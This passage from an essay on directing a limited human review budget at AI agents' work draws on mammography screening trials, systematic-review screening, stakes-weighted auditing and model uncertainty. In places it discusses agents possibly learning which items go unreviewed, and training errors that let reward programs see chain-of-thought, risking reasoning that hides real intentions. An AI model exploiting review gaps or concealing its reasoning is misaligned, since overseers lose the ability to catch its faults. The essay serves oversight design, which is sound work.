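A better measure of a ranking is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen faulty item scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one. But a ranking with an AUC close to 1 can still produce a poor review queue. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms*, measured an AUC of 0.976 for an AI system that scores breast scans, counting the cancers that radiologists had found. On average, then, 2.4% of the healthy scans ranked above a given cancer. Among a million items, 2.4% is 24,000, far more than most teams could review. A few very low-ranked cancers can raise this average while most rank near the top, but AUC alone does not show whether that happened.

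The more useful number is recall within the budget, the share of all faults that appear in the items people have time to review.

### A million items, 100 of them faulty

Suppose a company's agents produce a million items, of which 100 are faulty, and people can review 500. Even a monitor that flags 90% of the faulty items and only 1% of the sound ones would flag 90 faulty items and 9,999 sound ones, for a total of 10,089.

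*Precision*, the share of flagged items that are faulty, is 0.9% here. If the team draws its 500 reviews at random from the flagged items, it can expect 500 × 90/10,089 faulty items, or between four and five. The monitor's recall is 90%, but recall within the review budget is 4.5%, so the team misses about 95% of the faulty items. A random draw of 500 from the full million would contain 0.05 faulty items on average, so the monitor still improves the odds about ninetyfold. Reviewers may also overlook some of the four or five, especially because faults are so rare among the items they review.

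When faults are more common, a larger share of the same monitor's flags are correct. At the 2% base rate of the earlier example, a million items would include 20,000 faulty ones. The monitor would flag 18,000 of them along with 9,800 sound items, so 65% of its flags would be correct. *TiAb Review Plugin* (Kataoka, Banno and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect for a language model that screens studies for medical reviews. In a collection where 14% of the studies were relevant, 53% of the model's flags were correct. In five other collections, where 0.5% to 2% were relevant, only 2% to 15% of its flags were correct with the same settings, although its recall was about as high. A team that tests a monitor on a set with many planted faults will therefore overestimate the share of flags that will be correct in practice.

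Ranking flagged items by score can help a great deal. A flag records only that an item scored above the cut-off, and choosing flagged items at random ignores the rest of the score. Suppose that half of the flagged faulty items, but only 4% of the flagged sound ones, have very high scores. That makes 45 faulty items and 400 sound ones. People can review all 445 and have 55 reviews left. Recall within the budget is now 45%, ten times what it was, with the same monitor and reviewers.

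### Adding a second monitor

The team could also run a second, more expensive monitor on the flagged items. The first might read only an agent's final report, while the second reads the full record of the task or reruns the tests. If the first costs one cent per item and the second costs a dollar, running the second on everything would cost a million dollars, while running the first on everything and the second on only the 10,089 flagged items would cost about $20,000.

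Suppose the second monitor passes on 80% of the faulty items it reads and 4% of the sound ones. That leaves 72 faulty items and 400 sound ones, few enough for people to review them all.

| How the team picks up to 500 items | Faulty items among them | Recall within the budget |
|---|---|---|
| By lot from all items | 0.05 | 0.05% |
| By lot from the first monitor's flags | 4.5 | 4.5% |
| Highest scores among the flags | 45 | 45% |
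| Items that the second monitor also flags | 72 | 72% |

The assumed 4% may be too low. Every sound item the second monitor reads is one the first wrongly flagged, and a similar model using similar evidence is likely to make the same mistakes. If it keeps 20% of these sound items, the pile grows to about 2,070 items, and reviewing 500 of them finds 17 faulty ones. A second monitor is therefore most useful when it has different evidence, even if it is no more accurate overall.

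The second monitor also cannot recover the 10 faulty items that the first one never flagged. A team can lower the first monitor's cut-off to miss fewer faulty items, but the second monitor then has to read more items and rule out more sound ones.

Researchers who write systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a question, have long worked in stages like these. Kataoka and colleagues cite field data showing that the typical team screens the titles and abstracts of about 2,900 records, reads the full text of 8% and includes 1%.

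### The MASAI trial

The best field evidence on using scores to direct human review is a Swedish trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI). In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this double reading or to reading with Transpara, an AI system that scores each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, report that 7.2% of scans in the AI group scored 10.

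The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. Only some were already visible on the scan. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published this result in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The table combines it with the workload figures from Hernström and colleagues.

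| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (recall, counting interval cancers as missed) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

In a trial of AI-supported mammography screening, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and screening did not get worse. The trial aimed to show that AI support would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The rate was 0.88 times that of the control group (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the trial narrowly met its target. Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports a 12% reduction in interval cancers, but the confidence interval is also compatible with no reduction or a small increase.

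The evidence for higher sensitivity is stronger statistically but harder to interpret. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers probably would not have been diagnosed within two years without AI. Finding them early may well be useful, since many were small invasive tumours, but some might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in low-grade in situ cancers, where unnecessary treatment is the greatest concern.

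The ranking itself was very good. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) gives the distribution of cancers by score for roughly the first 40,000 women in the AI group.

| AI score | Scans | Cancers found | Scans per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, top 1% or so | 490 | 136 | 4 |
| 10, the rest | 2,385 | 72 | 33 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
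| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |

Reading only the 7% of scans that scored 10 would have covered 208 of these 244 cancers, or 85%. But that figure overstates the ranking's recall, because the table includes only cancers that the radiologists found, and they looked hardest at the high-scoring scans. Two radiologists read each of those scans. They could see the score, and they were told to call back women with scores in the top 1% unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

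Larsen and colleagues avoided this problem by running the same version of Transpara on 117,709 old Norwegian scans, which two radiologists had read without AI. The tenth of scans with the highest scores contained 87% of the cancers that the radiologists had found but only 45% of the interval cancers, or 78% of all the cancers combined. A newer version of the software raised the share of radiologist-detected cancers in the top tenth to 93.5%, but the share of interval cancers stayed at about 45%. With the update, 23 interval cancers rose into the top group and 24 dropped out of it. A team that upgrades its monitor should therefore expect the new version to miss some faults that the old one would have caught, even if the new one is better overall.

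### What the trial does not isolate

Besides using scores to set the number of readers, MASAI had the AI mark suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or higher, and radiologists switched these marks on after their own first look. The marks may explain much of the increase in cancers found. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* summarises a Korean study that did not use scores to send scans to one reader or two. In that study, single readers found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI detection support and 5.01 without it. The review advises against combining the Korean results with MASAI's because the trials tested different things, so one cannot simply subtract one effect from the other.

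Seeing the scores may also have changed how the radiologists read. The trial's designers hoped it would, and expected radiologists to miss less when they knew a scan was high-risk and raise fewer false alarms when they knew it was low-risk, as the research on rare targets would predict. Lång told Allegretto that the team is now running the AI on the control group's scans to check whether this happened.

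Every scan still had a human reader, too. The trial showed that second readings can be moved to where they are most useful. That is a much milder step than leaving items unread, as a team does with 910 of its 1,000 items when it reviews only 90. An earlier meta-analysis, cited by Lång and colleagues, estimated that a second reader finds 0.44 extra cancers per 1,000 women, or about 9% of the control group's detection rate. Even dropping the second reader for everyone might therefore have missed few cancers.

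Retrospective data suggest that leaving low-scoring scans unread might also work. In Larsen and colleagues' Norwegian data, the newer software gave 68% of scans a score of 7 or lower, and those scans contained 10 of the 737 cancers that radiologists had found. With the older version, the low-scoring scans contained 32. Low-scoring scans also contained many interval cancers, but two radiologists had already missed those, so they would have been missed either way. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* reports a similar result for an older sample, in which leaving scans with scores of 1 to 5 unread would have cut the reading by 54% and missed 1.6% of the cancers found at screening. Neither study tested this on women awaiting results.

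Tumours also do not learn which scans get a second reader, but an AI agent might learn which items go unread. And Transpara's developers could train and test it on more than 200,000 scans, with over 10,000 marked cancers confirmed by biopsy. A monitor for misleading experiment reports in AI research would probably have far fewer confirmed examples to learn from.

### Screening studies for systematic reviews

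Choosing studies for a systematic review is closer to reviewing AI work, because both involve judging text against written criteria. The relevant studies correspond to faulty items, and the studies cannot change in response to the screening.

In Kataoka and colleagues' main test, a language model read 16,645 titles and abstracts from five reviews about sepsis and gave each a probability of being relevant. The prompt told it to include a study when in doubt. People would then read only the records with a probability of at least 0.5, which made up between 12% and 51% of the total. Recall was between 94% and 100%, with four relevant studies missed in total. Aigner and colleagues use a recall of 86% as the benchmark for a single human screener, so a model may miss fewer relevant studies than one person reading everything. This comparison is rough because the figures come from different reviews.

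Because the cut-off was fixed, the share of records people had to read varied from 12% to 51%. A team with time to read a fifth of the records would have finished early on some of these reviews and run out of time on others, where it could not have counted on 94% recall. Kataoka and colleagues also tried nine other models on the collection they had used to choose their settings. None had higher recall, and the most recent ones tended to raise fewer false alarms but miss more relevant studies. That makes them a worse choice when people have time to read the extra flags, though they may be useful when time is short.

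Repke and colleagues simulated a different method on 81 real collections. People start with 500 random records, then a model ranks the rest and keeps learning from their decisions. To find 99% of the relevant records, people would have had to read 32% of all records in the easier cases (the first quartile), 49% in the median case and 66% in the harder ones (the third quartile). These savings are much smaller than one might expect from the mammography results, partly because 99% is a demanding target and the last few relevant records tend to be ones the model ranks badly.

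The simulations also showed that a run of clean reviews can be misleading. Relevant studies often stopped appearing for a while and then turned up again, probably because the model had exhausted one kind of relevant study and had not yet learned to recognise another. A common rule is to stop after a certain number of irrelevant records in a row. People following this rule would have found only about a third of the relevant studies, on average, across the settings that Repke and colleagues tried.

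Only one of the 15 stopping rules tested always reached its recall target before stopping. A co-author of the paper helped develop it. With a target of 95%, people using this rule kept reading after they had reached the target, through an average of 34% of the remaining records. A team reviewing AI work will usually run out of time long before any such rule would end the review. But if its last fifty reviews were all clean, the team may draw the same wrong conclusion, that the items further down the queue are clean too.

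## How should the stakes of a decision change its place in the queue?

Ranking by suspicion score treats every fault as equally bad. That is a reasonable simplification in cancer screening, but the harm from faults in AI agents' work varies far more, from a wasted afternoon to months of spoiled results. The value-of-information formula accounts for this through the stakes, *H*. For an item that the team would otherwise accept, doubling *H* raises the value of a review as much as doubling the chance of a fault.

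### Estimating the harm

Few people could put a figure on *H* for a research script straight away, but they can estimate its parts:

stakes = direct harm that the team cannot undo + number of dependants × chance that the fault changes each one × cost of each change.

A *dependant* is any later piece of work that relies on the item. The longer a fault in the item goes undiscovered, the more dependants it has. Suppose two new experiments use a script each week. A fault that crashes the script on its first day affects almost nothing, while one that produces plausible but wrong numbers for ten weeks affects 20 experiments.

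People can undo most of what agents do. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a command or sending a message). About 0.8% looked irreversible, though Anthropic could not tell which actions were simulated. The share of review items with an irreversible action is probably larger, because one item may contain many calls. If every item had 100 calls and the irreversible ones fell at random, 55% of items would contain at least one. Irreversible calls probably cluster in certain jobs, which would lower that share.

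Reversibility also affects when a review is useful. Once an agent has emailed a customer, a review cannot unsend the message. An irreversible action belongs near the top of the queue before it happens and much lower afterwards, when reviewers can only limit the damage and learn from it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that checking afterwards is not enough where irreversible actions would leave an unacceptable risk. It recommends holding such an action for approval while the agent continues with any work that does not depend on it. If the agent has to stop all work, companies may cut back on oversight to avoid the delays.

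### Flaws that spread through research

Suppose a team's agents are studying whether a model misreports its own work. One agent writes a scoring script that labels each of the model's reports honest or misleading. Six experiments use the script, three of them also use a shared dataset, and a summary draws on all six. Another agent does an exploratory run with its own code, which nobody else uses. Redoing each wrong result takes 10 units of work, and for now assume that a fault in one piece of work spoils everything that relies on that work.

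| Item | Dependants | Stakes | Chance of a fault | Stakes × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory run | 0 | 10 | 12% | 1.2 |
| One of the three experiments using the dataset | 1 | 20 | 8% | 1.6 |
| Shared dataset | 4 | 50 | 5% | 2.5 |
| Scoring script | 7 | 80 | 4% | 3.2 |

Ranking by suspicion alone puts the exploratory run first and the script last. Multiplying suspicion by the stakes reverses the order. The best time to review the script is before anyone uses it, so the count of its dependants should include those the team expects as well as those that already exist. Otherwise a new script would always look unimportant.

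The order depends heavily on the assumption that a fault spoils every dependant. Medicine offers a rare measurement of how often faults spread this way. In *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) traced 1,330 retracted clinical trials to 847 systematic reviews that had used their data. When they recalculated 3,902 pooled results without the retracted trials, 8.4% changed direction and 16.0% gained or lost statistical significance. If a fault changed only 16% of dependants in the example, the script's stakes would fall from 80 to about 21, and the exploratory run would be first again.

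A faulty scoring script is probably worse than one bad trial among many, because it affects every number in an experiment. Xu and colleagues found a similar tendency in pooled results, which were more likely to change direction when they drew on fewer studies. *HLE-Verified* (2026) checked and revised the questions and answers in Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used test of expert knowledge, and the scores of eight models rose by an average of 7 to 10 points. Flaws in a benchmark may do little harm to comparisons between models if they lower all the scores by similar amounts, but they may still invalidate claims about how good any one model is. Checking a benchmark is also error-prone. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes an audit of five popular safety benchmarks in which several faults in the audit procedure would have changed the main findings if nobody had caught them.

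After a fault is found, the results that depend on it still need to be corrected. According to *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*, only 5% of systematic reviews were corrected after a retraction. An AI team can do better if it records which version of a script each result used and reruns the affected results. Those records need to be detailed, because two results that cite the same benchmark may have used different code. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) found that 61% of the code repositories for AI safety benchmarks needed changes before they would run, and different researchers may make different changes.

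AI companies have had faults like this in their own training. Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview disclosed that a technical error had exposed the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, to the programs that reward it during training. Developers try to avoid this because a model could learn to write reasoning that earns reward but leaves out its real intentions. The error affected about 8% of the episodes in one stage of training, and it also affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know how much it changed the model's reasoning. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* describes a similar mistake in the training of several released OpenAI models. OpenAI found the mistake later with an automated system, and its analyses showed no clear damage.

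A few hours of human review might have caught Anthropic's error early. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* estimates that reading 100 random samples of what the reward programs received would probably have been enough, if the reader knew what to look for. The error affected 8% of samples, so 100 random samples would almost certainly have included some of them. But a separate error in training Opus 4.6 affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training, and 100 random samples would have had less than a 1% chance of including one. Redwood Research suggests directing some audits at the most influential parts of training, which amounts to choosing samples by their stakes.

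### Fixed tiers

The simplest way to use stakes is to list the actions that people must always review. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes three tiers. The system allows and logs reads of low-risk information, checks medium-risk operations automatically, and requires the owner's approval for payments, deletions, deployments, permission changes and messages to outsiders. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) assigns tiers to agents instead of actions, based on how many steps an agent takes between human checks, whether people can reverse its actions, and how much its failure could affect. An agent that makes irreversible payments with little review therefore gets a stricter tier than one that drafts internal memos, even if both run on the same model.

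Assigning a tier doesn't require estimating the chance of a fault, so a low suspicion score cannot exempt a payment from review. A research team could similarly require a review of all shared scoring code before its first use. But tiers are crude, since a tier for all payments would include both a $5 refund and a $500,000 transfer.

A tier's size also does not adjust to the review budget. If 200 of the day's 1,000 items fall in the top tier and reviewers can check only 90, they must either rush or find another way to choose among the 200. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* treats the right number of approval requests as an open research question. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* suggests relaxing approval requirements as agents prove reliable. That makes sense for common faults, but 100 clean deployments are weak evidence about a failure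 that happens once in 10,000 deployments.

### Multiplying stakes by probability

Ranking decisions by stakes × chance of a fault can separate large transfers from small refunds, and unreliable agents from reliable ones. The closest test of this idea concerns test runs rather than human reviews. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) examines which tests of an agent to run, and which to repeat, when the budget allows only a few runs of each.

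Maji and Ghose Chowdhury used 824 recorded trials of an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which handled 70 airline customer-service scenarios. Each scenario had a fixed impact score based on what it called for: 5 for an irreversible action, 4 for other changes that required a payment or confirmation, 3 for the remaining changes and 1 for looking up information. Several policies selected trials one at a time and received each result before selecting the next. They added up the impact scores of the failures each policy found and compared the total with that of an oracle that was given every outcome in advance.

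| Policy | 50 trials | 300 trials | 700 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (each scenario in turn) | 24.9% | 37.0% | 81.2% |
| Highest failure rate so far | 66.5% | 70.4% | 99.9% |
| Impact × failure rate so far | 82.1% | 82.5% | 99.9% |
| Thompson sampling with scenario features | 86.1% | 90.1% | 99.7% |

*Thompson sampling* randomly draws a failure rate for each scenario from those plausible given the results so far, then multiplies it by the impact score. It runs the scenario with the highest product. A scenario with few trials has a wide range of plausible rates, so its draw is sometimes high enough for it to be run. This version also used features, such as whether a scenario involved a payment, to predict the failure rates of untried scenarios.

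With 50 trials, or 6% of the corpus, Thompson sampling recovered 86% of the impact-weighted failures that the oracle could find, 3.5 times as much as the 25% recovered by uniform allocation. The ratio fell to 2.4 at 300 trials and 1.2 at 700, by which point any policy would have run most of the corpus.

Most of the gain at 50 trials came from learning which scenarios fail. Choosing scenarios by failure rate alone raised the share from 25% to 67%. Including impact raised it to 82%, and the more elaborate method added only four more points. The two simpler policies each found about 42 failures in 50 trials, but including impact raised the average score of those failures from about 4.0 to 4.9 out of 5.

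Human review would probably gain less. These tests compared each result with a known answer, whereas reviewers have to read every item and miss some faults. The tests also counted repeated failures of one scenario in full, although a reviewer would learn less from the fifth than from the first. And because the tests used the same impact scores to make choices and measure success, a wrong score could not hurt the result. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn that in real use an incomplete score could lead a team to under-test the scenarios that matter most.

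### Drawing items in proportion to size

Financial auditors use *monetary unit sampling* to favour large items without excluding small ones. The auditor samples individual dollars instead of invoices, then examines every invoice that contains a sampled dollar.

Suppose five invoices total $2,000 and an auditor wants to examine two. The auditor numbers the dollars from 1 to 2,000, picks a random dollar from the first 1,000, and takes that dollar and the one 1,000 places after it.

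| Invoice | Amount | Its dollars | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | 1–100 | 10% |
| B | $250 | 101–350 | 25% |
| C | $50 | 351–400 | 5% |
| D | $1,000 | 401–1,400 | 100% |
| E | $600 | 1,401–2,000 | 60% |

If the starting point is 320, the auditor selects the 320th and 1,320th dollars and examines the invoices containing them, B and D. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022), the Irish edition of the international standard on audit sampling, calls this method "value-weighted selection". It notes that the method directs effort to larger items and can allow smaller samples.

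A team reviewing AI work could pick items at random, with probability proportional to their stakes, or to stakes × chance of a fault if it trusts its suspicion scores. If the team had time for only one of the four research items above, the second method would pick the scoring script 38% of the time, the dataset 29%, the experiment 19% and the exploratory run 14%. The expected loss of the picked item would average 2.4, compared with 3.2 if the team always picked the script. The team would give up a quarter of the benefit to give every item some chance of review, which may be worthwhile if agents could learn which items people skip.

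The method relies on recorded sizes, so an invoice entered at $10 that should read $10,000 is unlikely to be selected, and one entered at zero cannot be. Auditors usually test zero balances separately, according to AccountingTools' *Monetary unit sampling definition*. A team would need a similar check on items labelled harmless, especially if the agents write the labels.

### When the estimates mislead

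Rare extreme harms can dominate any ranking that multiplies stakes by probability. Suppose an item has a one in 100,000 chance of a fault that would cost 10 million. Its expected loss is 100, about the same as 30 scoring scripts. If the chance is one in a million, its expected loss is 10, about the same as three scripts. A few thousand items are too few to tell these two probabilities apart, so the order of the queue depends on the probability of the fault, which is the number people know least about.

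Review is also too weak a safeguard for such an item, because a 70% catch rate would still leave an expected loss of 30. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* argues that when a harm is irreversible and larger than an organisation can accept, either the agent should not have permission to cause it, or the action should need separate authorisation that involves no agents.

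More ordinary estimates also mislead once a team sorts by them. An item can reach the top because its stakes are high or because somebody overestimated them, so the top of the list contains too many overestimates. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). If three options are equally good and the estimates are unbiased, the one that looks best will on average fall short of its estimate by 0.85 standard deviations of the error. The gap is smaller when the options really differ. For options one standard deviation apart, Smith and Winkler first reported a gap of 0.22, then revised it to 0.54 in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007). The gap grows with the number of options. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* puts it at about two standard deviations for 30 options, and it would be more than three for 1,000 equally good ones.

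Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what one would have expected beforehand. In the simplest version, called *shrinkage*, the team moves each estimate towards the average:

corrected estimate = average + *a* × (estimate − average), where *a* = *V*/(*V* + *E*).

*V* is the variance of the true values and *E* is the variance of the errors, so noisier estimates move further toward the average. Suppose the expected loss per item averages 3, with a standard deviation of 2. Software estimates the first item's loss at 7 by counting its dependants, with a typical error of 1. An AI model guesses 13 for the second item from a short description, with a typical error of 4. The values of *a* are 0.8 and 0.2, so the corrected estimates are 6.2 and 5, and the first item now outranks the second.

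If all estimates are equally noisy, shrinkage leaves the order unchanged. The curse then mainly affects a manager who adds up the estimates to decide whether to hire another reviewer, because the total will be too high. It also does less damage in a review queue than in an investment decision, since an overrated item uses up one review and the reviewer may notice the error.

Shrinkage is harder to apply in practice than in the example, because a team has to estimate *V* and *E* as well. *Valuing Winners* (2026) compared several ways to correct the estimated value of a selected winner and found that the best one depends on how much the options differ, which a team may not know. If an uncertain estimate is enormous because the stakes really are, shrinking it towards the average can also hide a real catastrophe. That is a good reason to use fixed tiers for the worst known actions, even if the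 team ranks everything else by expected loss.

Small faults can add up even when none of them ranks high in the queue. Suppose reviewers check the top 90 items, which have an average expected loss of 3, and leave the other 910, which average 0.4. The total expected loss is 270 for the reviewed items and 364 for the unreviewed ones. Under the standard that IAASA publishes, auditors limit the total error they will tolerate in what they sample, partly because errors that are immaterial individually may be material together. If 20% of the items hold 90% of the value, an auditor who samples only those items can draw conclusions only about that 90%. The auditor needs a separate sample or other evidence for the remaining 10%, unless it is immaterial as a whole.

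A team could likewise queue a whole class of items as a single entry. If 300 of those 910 items are routine data-cleaning changes, their combined expected loss is 120, which justifies reading a dozen to see whether the agent keeps making the same mistake. Small errors do the most damage when they are all in the same direction. A hundred one-unit errors add up to a hundred in that case, but typically to only about ten if their directions are random. Copies of one model may well share a bias, so a hundred slightly optimistic safety results could make a summary badly wrong even though none ranked high enough for review.

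## Do uncertainty and disagreement between models lead reviewers to the errors?

Ranking items by expected loss requires an estimate of the chance that each one contains a fault. A monitor's suspicion score is one estimate. A model's uncertainty and disagreement between models provide two others, which a team can obtain without knowing the right answers. Both find ordinary mistakes much more often than random selection does. They are much worse at finding mistakes that a model makes confidently or that several models make together, and such mistakes are common.

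### When to hand a case to a person

The engineer C. K. Chow worked out the basic rule in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), a paper about machines that recognise patterns such as printed characters. The machine may pass a doubtful case to a person instead of classifying it. It should do so whenever its best answer has less than a 1 − *t* chance of being right, where *t* is the loss from passing a case on divided by the loss from a wrong answer. For a team that pays *q* for a review and loses *H* by accepting a fault, *t* is *q*/*H*. With *q* = 1 and *H* = 100, a person should check every answer less than 99% likely to be right.

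Chow's rule needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that a model is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. Researchers usually measure miscalibration with the *expected calibration error*. They group answers into bands by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 95% confidence, of which 80 are right, and 100 at 60% confidence, of which 60 are right. The gaps are 15 points and 0, so the expected calibration error is 7.5 points.

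Even a well-calibrated model's confidence may not help reviewers decide which answers to check first. A model that is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but reviewers can't use its confidence to find the 10% that are wrong.

Releasing the answers a model is surest of and holding back the rest is called *selective prediction*. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, treat a fixed review budget as a case of it and give the share of errors left among the unreviewed answers:

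remaining error rate = base rate × (1 − recall) / (1 − share reviewed).

If 10% of answers are wrong and people review the 5% ranked most likely to be wrong, the error rate among the unreviewed answers falls to 5.3% when every reviewed answer is wrong. It stays at 10% when the ranking is no better than chance.

### How unsure is the model?

Researchers estimate a language model's uncertainty in three main ways. The simplest is to ask the model how confident it is in each answer. The second is to use *token probabilities*. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) as it writes, and low probabilities for the tokens in an answer suggest doubt. In a variant, researchers show the model its own answer, ask if it is correct, and record the probability the model gives to the word "true" or "yes". The third way is to ask the same question several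 times and count how many answers match. Eight repeats add about eight times the computing used for the original answer.

The usefulness of stated confidence depends heavily on the model. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave six leading models 41 questions about invented financial documents, three times each, and asked for a confidence from 0 to 100. When the folder contained only the relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol put all 123 of its answers at 90 or above, and 83% were right. Reviewing only answers below 90 would therefore have caught none of its errors. Anthropic's Fable 5 gave more useful confidence ratings. In a harder version, with the relevant documents buried among others, 37 of its 118 answers with a numerical confidence were below 90, including 14 of the 23 wrong ones.

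In the harder version, the six models got between 20% and 33% of the questions wrong. None declined to answer, though the test gave no credit for declining. Of the wrong answers, 72% came with a confidence of at least 80. A later check found that the marking software had rejected some correct answers, and provisional regrading lowered the high-confidence share of wrong answers to about half.

Better models are not reliably better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that the larger model in each generation was better calibrated and that more reasoning broadly helped, but that newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) found that extra reasoning can hurt calibration. On logic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much worse calibrated when it rated its answer after solving the problem than when it rated its chances beforehand. *Stress-Testing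 the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) measured calibration errors of 12 to 13 points on mathematical proofs for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, and larger errors for the other models.

Long tasks seem to be harder to judge than single questions. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models each assess coding agents built on the same model, on 100 programming tasks. After reading the finished code, the models predicted average success rates of 61% to 77%, while the true rates were 22% to 35%. Their predictions also barely distinguished successes from failures, with an AUC between 0.51 and 0.58, where 0.5 is chance.

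Asking the models to look for bugs first made them less overconfident, but GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates about as much for good code as for bad, so the order of the review queue did not improve. A simple statistical rescaling improved its calibration far more, cutting the error from 42 points to 1, but rescaling cannot change the order either. Calling a person when confidence drops partway through a task would not have worked well, because Claude's confidence fell during 97% of tasks, and how often or how far it fell was only slightly related to the outcome. The models are about a year old and the samples are small, so the exact figures matter less than how far the confidence was from the results.

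### Errors found at a fixed review share

Gulati and Wunder compared two ways of ranking answers to primary-school word problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (MATH). One used the model's own judgement, meaning the probability it gave to "yes" when asked whether its solution was correct. The other used a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations and was trained on answers already marked right or wrong. The last three columns give the share of all wrong answers that fall within the 5% of answers people would review. The "best possible" column follows from the share of answers that are wrong.

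| Model and test | Answers wrong | Best possible | Own judgement | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 6% | 82% | 26% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 8% | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 18% | 28% | 12% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 18% | 27% | 20% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 27% | 19% | 16% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 49% | 10% | 8% | 10% |

The percentages in the bottom rows are low mostly because so many answers were wrong. When half the answers are wrong, reviewing 5% of the answers can find at most a tenth of the errors, and the probe came very close to that limit. Random selection would have found 5% of the errors in every row, so even the model's own judgement found 1.6 to 6 times as many.

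Most errors still went unreviewed. For Llama on GSM8K, reviewing the 5% of answers chosen by the model's own judgement lowered the error rate among the remaining answers from 17.8% to 16.5%, while reviewing the 5% chosen by the probe lowered it to 14.5%. The probe also needs access to the model's internals and marked answers from the same kind of work. Probes trained on one test did worse on the other in all six trials, and in five the model's own judgement was the better guide.

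The advantage over random selection shrinks as the share of answers reviewed grows. In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) tested three small models on questions about company filings, and they got 30% to 40% of them wrong. Using the models' assessments of their own answers to choose which to review caught 18% to 22% of the errors when 10% of answers were reviewed, and 32% to 37% when 20% were. *Pinocchio* (2026) reports that people who reviewed the least certain half of the answers from newer models would have seen 83% of the errors. That is a good result for a team that can review half of the output, but the team in the earlier example could review 9%.

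### Confident errors

A queue sorted by uncertainty puts confident answers last, even when they are wrong. Reviewers miss these errors if the budget runs out before they reach the end of the queue.

Wang measured how common confident errors are by asking each question eight more times. Qwen3-8B gave the same answer all eight times to 82% of the questions, and 23% of those answers were wrong. These confident errors made up almost two thirds of all its errors, compared with a little under half for Gemma-2-9B. Llama-3.1-8B gave the same answer every time much less often, so confident errors were only about an eighth of its total.

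With a 20% review budget, random selection would catch 20% of these confident errors. Ranking by the model's own assessment caught 23% for Qwen, 22% for Gemma and 7% for Llama, even though it found nearly twice as many errors overall as random selection. Probes caught 26% to 40%, so the models' internal states contained some information that their outputs did not.

The largest group of confident errors, 38% to 53% depending on the model, came from picking the right figures but calculating wrongly. Repeating the question does little to expose such a mistake if the model makes it every time. For example, an agent that misreads "failures" in a log as "attempts" may produce the same wrong table on each run, with high token probabilities throughout. Gorbett and Jana (2026) argue in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* that a model's own output can show how confident it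 is but not whether that confidence is warranted, and they suggest using a second model.

### From committees to panels

The idea of using disagreement between models to choose what a person looks at goes back to *Query by Committee* (1992), by Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky. To reduce the number of labels needed from a human teacher, their method trains several models that all fit the examples labelled so far, then has the teacher label a new example on which the models disagree. In the simple cases they analysed, error fell exponentially with the number of labels, but much more slowly when the examples were chosen at random.

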